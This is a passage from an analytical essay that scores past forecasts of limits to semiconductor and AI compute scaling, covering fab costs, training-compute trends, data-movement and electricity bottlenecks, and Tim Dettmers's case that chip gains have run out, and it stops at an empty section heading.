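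The estimate could be too high or too low. Company research budgets also pay for work that has little to do with density, such as designing new products, which makes the increase look too large. But the economists assumed that density kept doubling every two years. Progress has since slowed, so a doubling now probably takes more researchers than they calculated.

Factories have become more expensive too, though not as quickly as Rock's law predicts. If the cost of a factory had doubled every four years from $14 billion in 2015, it would be about $94 billion in 2026. In July TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for four or more factories, including ones for packaging. That is at most about $25 billion each on average. Even so, TSMC plans to invest $60 to $64 billion in 2026, and in the second quarter it invested 39 cents for every dollar of revenue.

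Costs were rising exponentially in 1995, and Moore doubted that revenues could do the same for long. On the existing trend, the industry would make up a tenth of the world economy by 2025, and Moore said he would be surprised if it made up much more than one percent. At the end of 2023, The Chip Letter asked whether machine learning might create enough new demand to keep the investment going. So far it has. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by slightly more than 40 percent in 2026, and Wei attributes this mainly to AI.

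Few companies can still afford to make leading-edge chips. SemiWiki counted 19 with leading-edge factories in 2001 and four in 2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018. If TSMC decided that another generation would not pay for itself, only Intel and Samsung could try to make it.

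## How have forecasts that AI would run out of computing power fared?

AI companies now pay for much of TSMC's expansion, but forecasters have long doubted that their demand for computing power could keep growing. Most of their forecasts concern training, in which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its weights. Training compute, the number of operations in a training run, grew about 300,000-fold for the largest models between 2012 and 2018. Several researchers concluded that AI would soon run short of money, chips or electricity.

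### The $100 billion image classifier

One of the most specific forecasts concerned ImageNet, a benchmark that tests whether a program can name the object in a photograph. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues used 1,058 research papers to measure how much extra computing power had accompanied each gain in accuracy. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the Intel engineer who calculated limits on thin insulators.) The best classifier of the time, Noisy Student, got about 11.5 percent of the images wrong. Google had trained it for six days on roughly 1,000 TPUs, its own AI chips.

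In theory, making a model's predictions k times more accurate takes at least k² times as much data. Neural networks work best with more weights than data points, so the number of weights must also grow by a factor of k². The computing power needed for training is proportional to the data times the number of weights, so it rises by a factor of at least k⁴. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) put the exponent for ImageNet at nine or more, which means that halving the error takes over 500 times the computing power (2⁹ = 512). Recent progress suggested that the error would fall to 5 percent by 2025, and they estimated that reaching that level would take 10²⁸ operations and cost $100 billion.

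The $100 billion estimate doesn't follow from ninth-power scaling. Cutting the error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3⁹ is about 1,800, which would raise Noisy Student's estimated cost from $1 million to about $2 billion. The 2020 paper's table instead shows a 100,000-fold increase. That matches the paper's second exponent, about 14, which was based on the number of chips and the hours they ran (2.3¹⁴ ≈ 116,000). An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well and gave a cost of $10¹⁹. Thompson and colleagues warned that such predictions were imprecise, but most readers would not have guessed how imprecise.

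In 2022 Google's CoCa model reduced the error to 9 percent, and published results improved little over the next few years, partly because of flaws in the benchmark. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had estimated that at least 6 percent of its test labels were wrong, so a program that named every object correctly would still miss the 5 percent target.

The cost of the best classifiers also did not climb as the curve implied. Lohn and Musser (2022) reported in *AI and Compute* that the leading one had needed only two days on 512 TPUs, about a sixth of Noisy Student's chip time. That would cost roughly $200,000 at the rental price they used. Better algorithms are the most likely reason. Thompson and colleagues had themselves estimated that three years of algorithmic progress were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, although they doubted that this applied at the cutting edge.

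The forecast held on its own terms, in that nobody spent $100 billion to reach a 5 percent error rate. But developers bypassed it by moving on to language models, where more computing power brought larger rewards. The broader warning, that researchers must adapt deep learning or face "a future of much slower progress", cannot be tested because any efficiency gain counts as adapting.

### A trend that did break

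In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated the cost of staying on that trend at the cloud prices of the time.

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | About the same as |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
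| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | The US economy |

Even if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of continuing the trend would pass the size of the US economy in May 2027, only eleven months later. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend should break "within two to three years at the latest", and that it might have broken already.

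The forecasts that the old trend would not last were right. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and 2024. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, or about 4.5 times a year. On the old trend, a training run would have used about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, by which time the old trend would have reached about 2 × 10²⁹.

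This claim specified a quantity, a threshold and a date, and it held. Others had made the same claim less precisely. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from Stanford's long-running AI100 study, called the growth in model size "unsupportable". *On AI and Compute* reports that two researchers, Carey and Ben Garfinkel, had argued that the trend could not last.

Lohn and Musser's reasoning held up despite some large errors in their estimates. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and said this was probably too high. Nvidia, with most of the market, shipped 3.76 million data-centre graphics processors in 2023. But at 11.5-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the supply of chips moves the breaking point by only about a year. They also estimated that GPT-4 would take at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's later estimate of what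 OpenAI had used.

They were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected AI research to turn from larger training runs to better algorithms and specialised applications, and they thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as had been spent on the search for the Higgs boson. They also reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread language models over many more chips. The largest system they described had 4,480 graphics processors, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 in 2024. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* noted the slower growth in training compute and suggested that demand for the largest models was weakening too.

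Demand for computing did not weaken. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers research and serving customers as well as training, so no single model cost that much. Still, in 2021 Thompson and colleagues had cited a much smaller expense as a sign of strain. OpenAI had left a known mistake in GPT-3 because retraining the model, which had cost a little over $4 million to train the first time, would have cost too much.

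Better algorithms made up for part of the slowdown. Lohn and Musser cite a finding that matching the 2012 image classifier AlexNet took 1/25 as many operations by 2018, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, an improvement of about 2.8 times a year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, therefore grew about 20-fold a year on the old figures (11.5 × 1.7) and about 13-fold on the newer ones (4.5 × 2.8). The comparison is rough, because the old efficiency figure is for image recognition and the newer one is for language models, but it suggests that growth in effective compute slowed much less than growth in training compute did.

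### How moving data limits a training run

In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that progress in graphics processors would stop roughly between 2027 and 2035. The forecast rests on 1,948 chips released from 2006 to 2021, whose improvement came almost entirely from smaller transistors and more cores, and assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about the size of a silicon atom. It is not yet due. (Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that the useful gains were already over.)

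A developer can make up for slower chips by buying more, but only while the chips share the work efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated the limits of this approach. When a chip multiplies two square matrices with d rows, it performs about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. Below a certain size, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices of about 900 rows to avoid this.

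Splitting a training run over more chips makes each chip's matrices smaller. Developers can give each chip different text, different layers of the model or different parts of the same layer. Some models consist of separate "experts" that can run on different chips. All of these methods require the chips to exchange results, and the largest runs combine several of them.

Making a model larger adds work to each training step, but the number of chips needed grows faster. In each step, the model processes a batch of text before the developer's software updates the weights. Under a common rule, a model with N weights should train on about 20N tokens, which takes about 120N² FLOP in total. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and keeps the batch size and training time the same, the run needs 100 times as much arithmetic and therefore 100 times as many chips. Each step contains only ten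 times as much work, so each chip gets a tenth as much work per step.

Larger batches would solve this, but only up to a certain size. Training uses each batch to estimate how the model's weights should change, and a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate. Beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough that more text per step is mostly wasted. The critical batch size rises as models improve, but nobody has established how fast.

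Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that three-month training runs on H100s become noticeably less efficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding chips past that point still speeds up training, but each one contributes less.

A second threshold, which they call the latency wall, is absolute for a given method and type of hardware. Each step has to pass through the model's L layers forwards and then backwards, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way, and these 4L operations must happen one after another. If each takes at least a time τ, however many chips share it, then 20N/B steps with batches of B tokens take at least 4Lτ × 20N/B. This can't exceed the training time t, so

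N ≤ tB/(80Lτ)

For a three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion weights and would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

This is a conditional limit and a sensitive one, because training compute grows with the square of N. Doubling the batch size or halving the delay raises the wall fourfold, and training for nine months instead of three raises it ninefold. The point at which efficiency starts to fall moves even more:

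| Change to the H100 system or the training method | FLOP at which efficiency falls |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batches that grow faster with the amount of data | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batches that grow as fast as the Chinese company DeepSeek reported | 3 × 10³³ |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered the last figure rather optimistic. They put more hope in new training methods than in hardware, with good reason, because latency has improved more slowly than any other important property of AI hardware since 2017. But the first row understates what a developer can buy, because it assumes that the fastest links connect only eight chips, and Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that special high-bandwidth networks available in 2024 could raise the threshold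 to about 10³⁰.

The forecast is not yet due. In 2024 the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10²⁸ in around three years. At growth of 4 to 5 times a year, that 400-fold increase would take closer to four years, so late 2028 fits Epoch's own figures better. Leading companies have become secretive about their training methods, and no reliable public figure exists for the largest run of 2026. If growth continued at the same pace, that run would use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁸ in the forecast.

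Developers may run out of money first. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP, which Thompson and colleagues had priced at $100 billion, would have cost a little over $10 billion.

### Electricity and chips

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* compared the main obstacles to larger training runs. For each one, it estimated the largest run that would be possible by 2030:

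| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to become the first obstacle and the supply of chips the second, with physical delays well behind both. CNAS (2024) thought effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's within the cost and hardware limits it expected.

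The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 chips. Each needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, calculating with shorter numbers (fewer bits each) to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts. US data centres were using around 20 gigawatts in total, on average.

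Many people in the industry doubted that developers could get so much power in one place. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said it would be hard to find a site for a 5-gigawatt data centre, though there were sites for 1-gigawatt ones. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, two other utilities tried to limit it to 300 megawatts.

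Builders looked for power wherever they could get it. Meta bought the output of two solar farms, and Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Epoch AI calculated that a developer who had to pay for new gas power plants would spend only about 20 percent more on top of the cost of the chips, rising to 40 percent by 2030. Time was a bigger problem than money, as these typical US waiting times from 2024 show:

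| What a developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| A gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Large transformers | Up to 2 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | About 5 years |
| A new transmission line | About 10 years |

Chip supply was tight for similar reasons. In 2024 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which was nearly sold out until 2026, and the packaging that joins it to the processor. TSMC responded by planning to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month to 35,000 within a year. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone was shipping TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s a quarter. Analysts had expected Nvidia to ship about that many H100s in all of 2024.

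None of these shortages stopped the growth. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Supply still falls short of demand, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for AI-generated tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Such shortages raise prices and delay projects, but they also give suppliers a reason to expand.

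The time signals take to travel between data centres limits the size of a training run, and no supplier can relieve that limit. If a developer trained one model in data centres across the United States, linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, light would take 55 milliseconds to go round the loop. The sites would need two trips to combine their results after each step, so they could complete about 240 million steps in 300 days. Epoch AI calculated that, with batches of 60 million tokens, this would still allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times larger than the one it thought feasible by 2030.

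Chip supply can still slow the growth of training compute without stopping it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute has been growing 4- to 5-fold. Developers can outpace the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so their share could grow roughly fourfold. If their needs grow 4.5-fold a year and the total grows 2.5-fold, they will reach that limit in a little over two years. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a similar date. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, though it is too early to check this.

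## Have AI chips stopped improving?

Once a developer can't take a larger share of the world's chips, its growth depends partly on each chip getting better. Tim Dettmers thinks chips won't get much better. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, works at the Allen Institute for AI and specialises in running AI models with numbers stored in fewer bits. Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) is the fullest recent case that physical limits will stop AI from advancing much further. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means an AI system that can do whatever a human mind can, but Dettmers also requires it to do physical work.

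### The argument

Dettmers starts from the point that computation is physical, so a chip has to bring data together before it can combine them. Shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic more than that of moving data. He writes that a chip with 10 exaflops of arithmetic would be easy to build but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He also considers the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to the best that physics allows, so he expects little from new designs.

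Dettmers's next premise is that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. AI used to get them cheaply, because each generation of graphics processors delivered much more computing for the money. He says performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then chipmakers have added features that each help only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction), high-bandwidth memory, faster copying of data within the chip, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks there are no more such features left to add.

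Better ways of connecting the chips in a rack could still help until 2026 or 2027. After that, each further step in AI would require exponentially more resources, and Dettmers gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". He concluded that even a superintelligent AI couldn't set off runaway self-improvement, because there would be little left to improve in chips or the software that runs on them. He still expected AI to be useful throughout the economy.

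### Does moving data cost more than computing?

Reading a number from memory can take far more energy than multiplying it. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists the energy that basic operations take on a 45-nanometre chip. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading one such number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from DRAM.

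How much this matters depends on how often the chip uses each number it fetches. If it uses a number from DRAM once, fetching it takes more than 99 percent of the energy. If it uses the number a thousand times, as it can when multiplying large matrices, fetching adds only 0.64 picojoules to each multiplication.

Dettmers also writes that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay in a bare wire, but with repeaters the delay grows only in proportion to distance. The premise is otherwise sound, but it doesn't imply any particular date for the end of progress, and engineers have limited data movement for decades by reusing data.

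### Did performance per dollar peak in 2018?

This claim is easier to test because it names a quantity and a date. The answer depends on how long the numbers are. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 or fewer. Epoch AI lists these peak speeds for Nvidia's main AI chips, in trillions of operations a second:

| Chip | Year | 32-bit | 16-bit |
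|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 11 | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 310 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 |

The GB300, which uses the Blackwell Ultra processor, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after adjusting for inflation, according to Epoch AI. It is about seven times as fast with 32-bit numbers, so a dollar buys only a third more 32-bit computing than in 2016. With 16-bit numbers it is about 120 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 22 times as much 16-bit computing.

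Dettmers is therefore nearly right about 32-bit arithmetic on these chips, but Nvidia no longer puts much effort into it. The B200 of 2024 is slightly slower at it than the H100. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which used data on a larger group of processors up to 2023, found that 32-bit performance per dollar had doubled every 2.1 years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still uses the 32-bit measure, with a warning that AI training typically runs faster at lower precision.

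Tensor cores produced much of the 16-bit gain, and Dettmers counts them as a one-off, but the V100 already had them. The V100 cost about $10,000 around 2020, according to the research funder Coefficient Giving, and an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. The H100 does eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the V100, or about three times as much per dollar even before adjusting for inflation. So performance per dollar kept rising after 2018, even excluding the arrival of tensor cores and any move to shorter numbers.

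Epoch AI also has a measure that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no gain. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Someone with only the first eighteen months of data could have blamed a physical limit for slow growth that was due to the wait for a new product.

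Prices also include profit. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google gets its own chips at close to cost, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia raised its prices, performance per dollar would fall without any change in the hardware.

Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete, but chips kept getting more powerful in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

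Energy efficiency also improved faster at lower precision. In data up to 2023, the energy efficiency of AI processors doubled every three years for 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that it doubled about every two years for 16-bit arithmetic. Over a decade, the 32-bit rate gives a tenfold gain and the 16-bit rate about a 30-fold gain.

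### Where the gains came from

Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated what had made the company's chips about 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years:

| Source of improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32 bits to 8) | 16-fold |
| Instructions that each do more work | 12.5-fold |
| Better manufacturing, from "28 nm" to "5 nm" | 2.5-fold |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2-fold |

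The first figure fits the rule that a multiplier's energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so numbers a quarter as long take a sixteenth of the energy. The second reflects the energy used to handle instructions. Fetching and preparing an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95 percent of the energy is overhead. A tensor-core instruction has the same 30 picojoules of overhead but does 110 picojoules of arithmetic.

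These figures partly support Dettmers. Removing the rest of the overhead would let a tensor core do only about a quarter more work for the same energy (140/110 ≈ 1.27). The newest chips already use 4-bit numbers, and Dettmers, who has studied which formats work best, says any further change would either save memory but slow computing, or speed up computing but use more memory. Skipping zeros helps only when a model contains enough of them.

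In Dally's breakdown, better manufacturing contributed much less than shorter numbers and bigger instructions did. If that is right, an end to transistor shrinking would slow AI chips less than many people assume. But the breakdown probably understates manufacturing's role, because denser chips also made room for the extra arithmetic units. Epoch AI lists rising transistor counts first among the causes of faster AI chips.

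### Are one-off gains unusual?

Most improvements in chips have been one-offs. The industry could switch only once from aluminium to copper wiring, from nMOS to CMOS, or from air to water under the lithography lens. The main exception was scaling by Dennard's rules, which engineers could repeat every generation until the mid-2000s. Chips have kept improving since then through a series of one-offs, so the recent ones need not be the last. To establish that they are, Dettmers would have to show that nobody will find another, but his essay mostly just asserts this.

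Such an argument can still be right. Moore was correct in 1975 that designers had almost run out of wasted space to remove, although component counts kept growing, but more slowly.

Dally's talk included several possible sources of further gains. One is to store numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. Another is to give each small group of numbers its own scale, so that 4-bit numbers lose less accuracy. An experimental Nvidia chip that used the second method performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with 9 trillion for the H100 in Dally's figures. By the square rule, a factor of four comes from the experimental chip using 4-bit numbers, since the H100 figure is for 8-bit ones. The remaining gain is about 2.7-fold, and the chip achieved it at 0.46 volts, a voltage at which circuits run slowly.

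### Do existing chips have room to spare?

Dan Fu, who writes low-level software for AI chips, answered Dettmers a week later. Fu teaches at the University of California San Diego and is a vice president at Together AI, which sells computing power for AI and would lose business if customers believed that hardware had stopped improving. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his reply.

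Fu first argues that developers use existing chips poorly. Large training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, and chips running models for users often stay below 10 percent. Perfect software could therefore speed up such training runs at most fivefold, a one-time gain equal to about one year of growth in training compute at the current pace.

The figure for serving users is less promising than it looks, because chips generating text spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, no matter how good the software is. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* suggests that the share of memory bandwidth in use is often a more accurate measure for text generation.

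Better software can make the same chip faster. SemiAnalysis recorded a 110-fold increase in how fast an AMD chip ran one new DeepSeek model within 26 days. Most of that increase probably came from fixing software that nobody had yet adapted to the model. Nvidia's results on a standard set of training tests are more typical. Over two and a half years, new software made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast, while H100s with new software were up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100s were originally.

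Fu also argues that today's models are a poor measure of today's chips, because developers trained them on older ones. Epoch AI's sales figures support this. Blackwell chips made up about 20 percent of spending on AI chips at the end of 2024, 60 percent by mid-2025 and 79 percent at the end of 2025. Buyers also need time to install chips, and training takes months, so few of the models that Dettmers had seen by December 2025 could have made full use of Blackwell.

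Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026). They still disagreed about how much hardware performance was left to gain, but according to the episode notes, they agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Both thought AI agents were already valuable to people who gave them clear tasks and checked the results. Fu said agents could help write even the most demanding chip software.

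Dettmers had told readers that month to use agents or be left behind, though he had spent more than 100 hours building an agent system for his email and found ordinary Gmail faster. His advice to use agents is consistent with his argument, which is about how far AI will progress, not whether current AI is useful.

### Ten years of similar forecasts

Dettmers had made a similar argument long before. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, estimated how much computing it would take to match a human brain, and concluded that a technological singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) was unlikely this century. His estimate was

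8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 10²¹ operations a second

The first two numbers are the number of neurons in the brain and how many times each fires per second. The first bracket stands for a neuron's 10,000 synapses, or connections, at five moments in time, and the second for the 250 branches that carry signals into the neuron, also at five moments.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objected that this pairs every synapse with every branch, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A simulation could first total the signals on each branch and then combine the branches, so the two counts should be added, not multiplied. Byrnes's rough correction made the result about 50,000 times smaller, though he offered it only as a reason to distrust the original figure. Coefficient Giving's study of the same question found that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably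 be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second.

Dettmers then estimated when a supercomputer would reach 10²¹ in practical use. The fastest machine at the time, China's Tianhe-2, managed 5.8 × 10¹⁴ on a test that requires a lot of communication between processors, so reaching 10²¹ would take 21 doublings. Doubling about once a year would get there in 2037. Dettmers called that rate Moore's law, although Moore's doubling takes two years. Doubling every 1.8 years would take until 2053, and doubling every three years until 2078. He favoured the slowest rate because network speeds were doubling only every three years.

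Computing power grew much faster than that. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is 1.5 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations a second at peak, and at 20 percent utilisation it would be 3 × 10²⁰, or 19 of the 21 doublings in eleven years. The comparison favours Colossus 2, because Tianhe-2's test used 64-bit numbers and needed more communication. Most of the increase came from buying more chips.

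Dettmers was close to right about individual network links. The fastest carried 100 gigabits a second in 2015, and the links in Nvidia's H100 systems carried 400, a slower increase than he had assumed. But Nvidia connected each H100 to other chips with 18 such links, for a total of 7,200 gigabits a second.

About five years after the essay, Dettmers made a stronger claim in a forum comment, posting as tim_dettmers. He wrote that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers and that hardware would reach its hard limits "within a couple of years". He thought AI could realistically become 100 times more capable, and mentioned another factor of 10 to 100 from models that spread better over many chips. He did not say how to measure capability. If he meant training compute, his figures combine to at most a 10,000-fold increase, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute has already grown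 by about that much since 2020. He also called stacked memory barely economic because so much of it came out defective, but it is now the largest cost in an AI chip.

### What had happened by December 2026

Epoch AI combines results from many AI benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The highest score has since risen by 14 points a year, whereas models without this ability had gained 6. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. There was no plateau in 2026, though Dettmers had suggested in late 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark one.

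An index can rise even if chips don't improve, because developers can buy more chips, train for longer or find better methods. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while performance per dollar has recently grown 1.49-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second leaves growth of about 3.4-fold a year, which comes mostly from higher spending. If chips had stopped improving but spending had grown just as fast, training compute would still have more than tripled every year.

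The price of using AI has also fallen much faster than the price of computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Better chips can explain only a small part of that, and the rest must have other causes, such as better algorithms, smaller models and competition.

| Dettmers's claim | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
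|---|---|---|
| Electron tunnelling starts to matter in chips (2015) | 2016–2017 | Too late, since it had forced a change of insulator by 2007 |
| Transistors shrink to little more than a handful of atoms, and growth may slow (2015) | About 2025 | Transistors are still much larger, but density growth did slow |
| A supercomputer reaches 10²¹ practical operations a second (2015) | 2037–2078 | Not yet due, but almost reached on a looser measure |
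| AGI is at least a century away (Dettmers, 2017 comment) | 2117 or later | Not yet due |
| Chip performance per dollar has peaked (2025) | 2018 | Wrong, since performance per dollar kept rising at the precisions AI uses |
| Rack-level gains run out (2025) | 2026 or 2027 | Not yet due |
| Scaling becomes physically infeasible (2025) | December 2026 to December 2027 | Not yet due |

The last forecast could still come true for a different reason from the one Dettmers gave. Developers could run out of money for larger training runs while chips are still improving. Spending on the largest runs has grown exponentially for years, contrary to his claim that AI improved at roughly linear cost until now. Epoch AI puts the current growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a $1 billion run today would cost about $150 billion in four years.

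## What can and cannot be learned from this record?

Two of Dettmers's forecasts can be checked by the end of 2027. Someone who can't assess the physics might judge them by how earlier claims about limits turned out. People in the chip industry often cite that record as a reason to ignore the next warning. The table lists 25 claims that are specific enough to score and old enough to have an outcome.

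| Claim | Supposed limit | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallmark and Marcus, 1962 | Devices 10 µm across | Size | Passed |
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | Channels of 0.24 µm | Size | Passed |
| The 1 µm barrier, 1980s | Channels of 1–1.5 µm | Size | Passed |
| Thompson and colleagues, 1998 | Gates of 0.10 µm | Size | Passed |
| ITRS, 1999 | The 100 nm generation | Size | Passed |
| Kish, 2002 | Transistors of about 40 nm | Size | Passed |
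| Herriott, 1975 | Printing 5 µm lines with light | Size | Passed |
| Early X-ray researchers | Printing 1 µm with light | Size | Passed |
| Hagmeister | Printing 0.5 µm with light | Size | Passed |
| Moore, 1995 | Printing 0.18 µm with light | Size | Passed |
| MIT Technology Review, 1999 | Printing 100 nm with light | Size | Passed |
| Moore, 2005 | Near-atomic transistors by 2015–2025 | Size | Passed |
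| Brooks, 2017 | Features too small to halve | Size | Passed |
| SPIE, 2008 | 37 nm half-pitch in one exposure | Size | Held but bypassed |
| ITRS, 2016 | No shorter gates after 2021 | Size | Probably held, but bypassed |
| Moore, 1975 | Doubling every year cannot last | Trade-off | Held |
| Davari and colleagues, 1995 | Lower voltage costs speed or leakage | Trade-off | Held but bypassed |
| Wulf and McKee, 1995 | Memory stalls processors within ten years | Trade-off | Passed |
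| Miller and Ozaktas, 1997 | Data rate of a plain cable of given size | Trade-off | Held but bypassed |
| Zhirnov and colleagues, 2003 | Density and speed cannot both keep rising | Trade-off | Held but bypassed |
| Kogge's study, 2008 | No practical exaflop machine by 2015 | Trade-off | Held |
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2011 | Multicore gains at fixed power and area | Trade-off | Held but bypassed |
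| Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020 | $100 billion for a 5% ImageNet error | Trade-off | Held but bypassed |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 11.5-fold yearly growth in training compute | Trade-off | Held |
| Dettmers, 2025 | Performance per dollar peaked in 2018 | Trade-off | Passed |

"Trade-off" here includes claims about budgets and growth rates. The table leaves out forecasts that are not yet due, such as Iwai's 5-nanometre gate, and untestable remarks, such as Bohr's about wiring.

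### What separates the claims that held?

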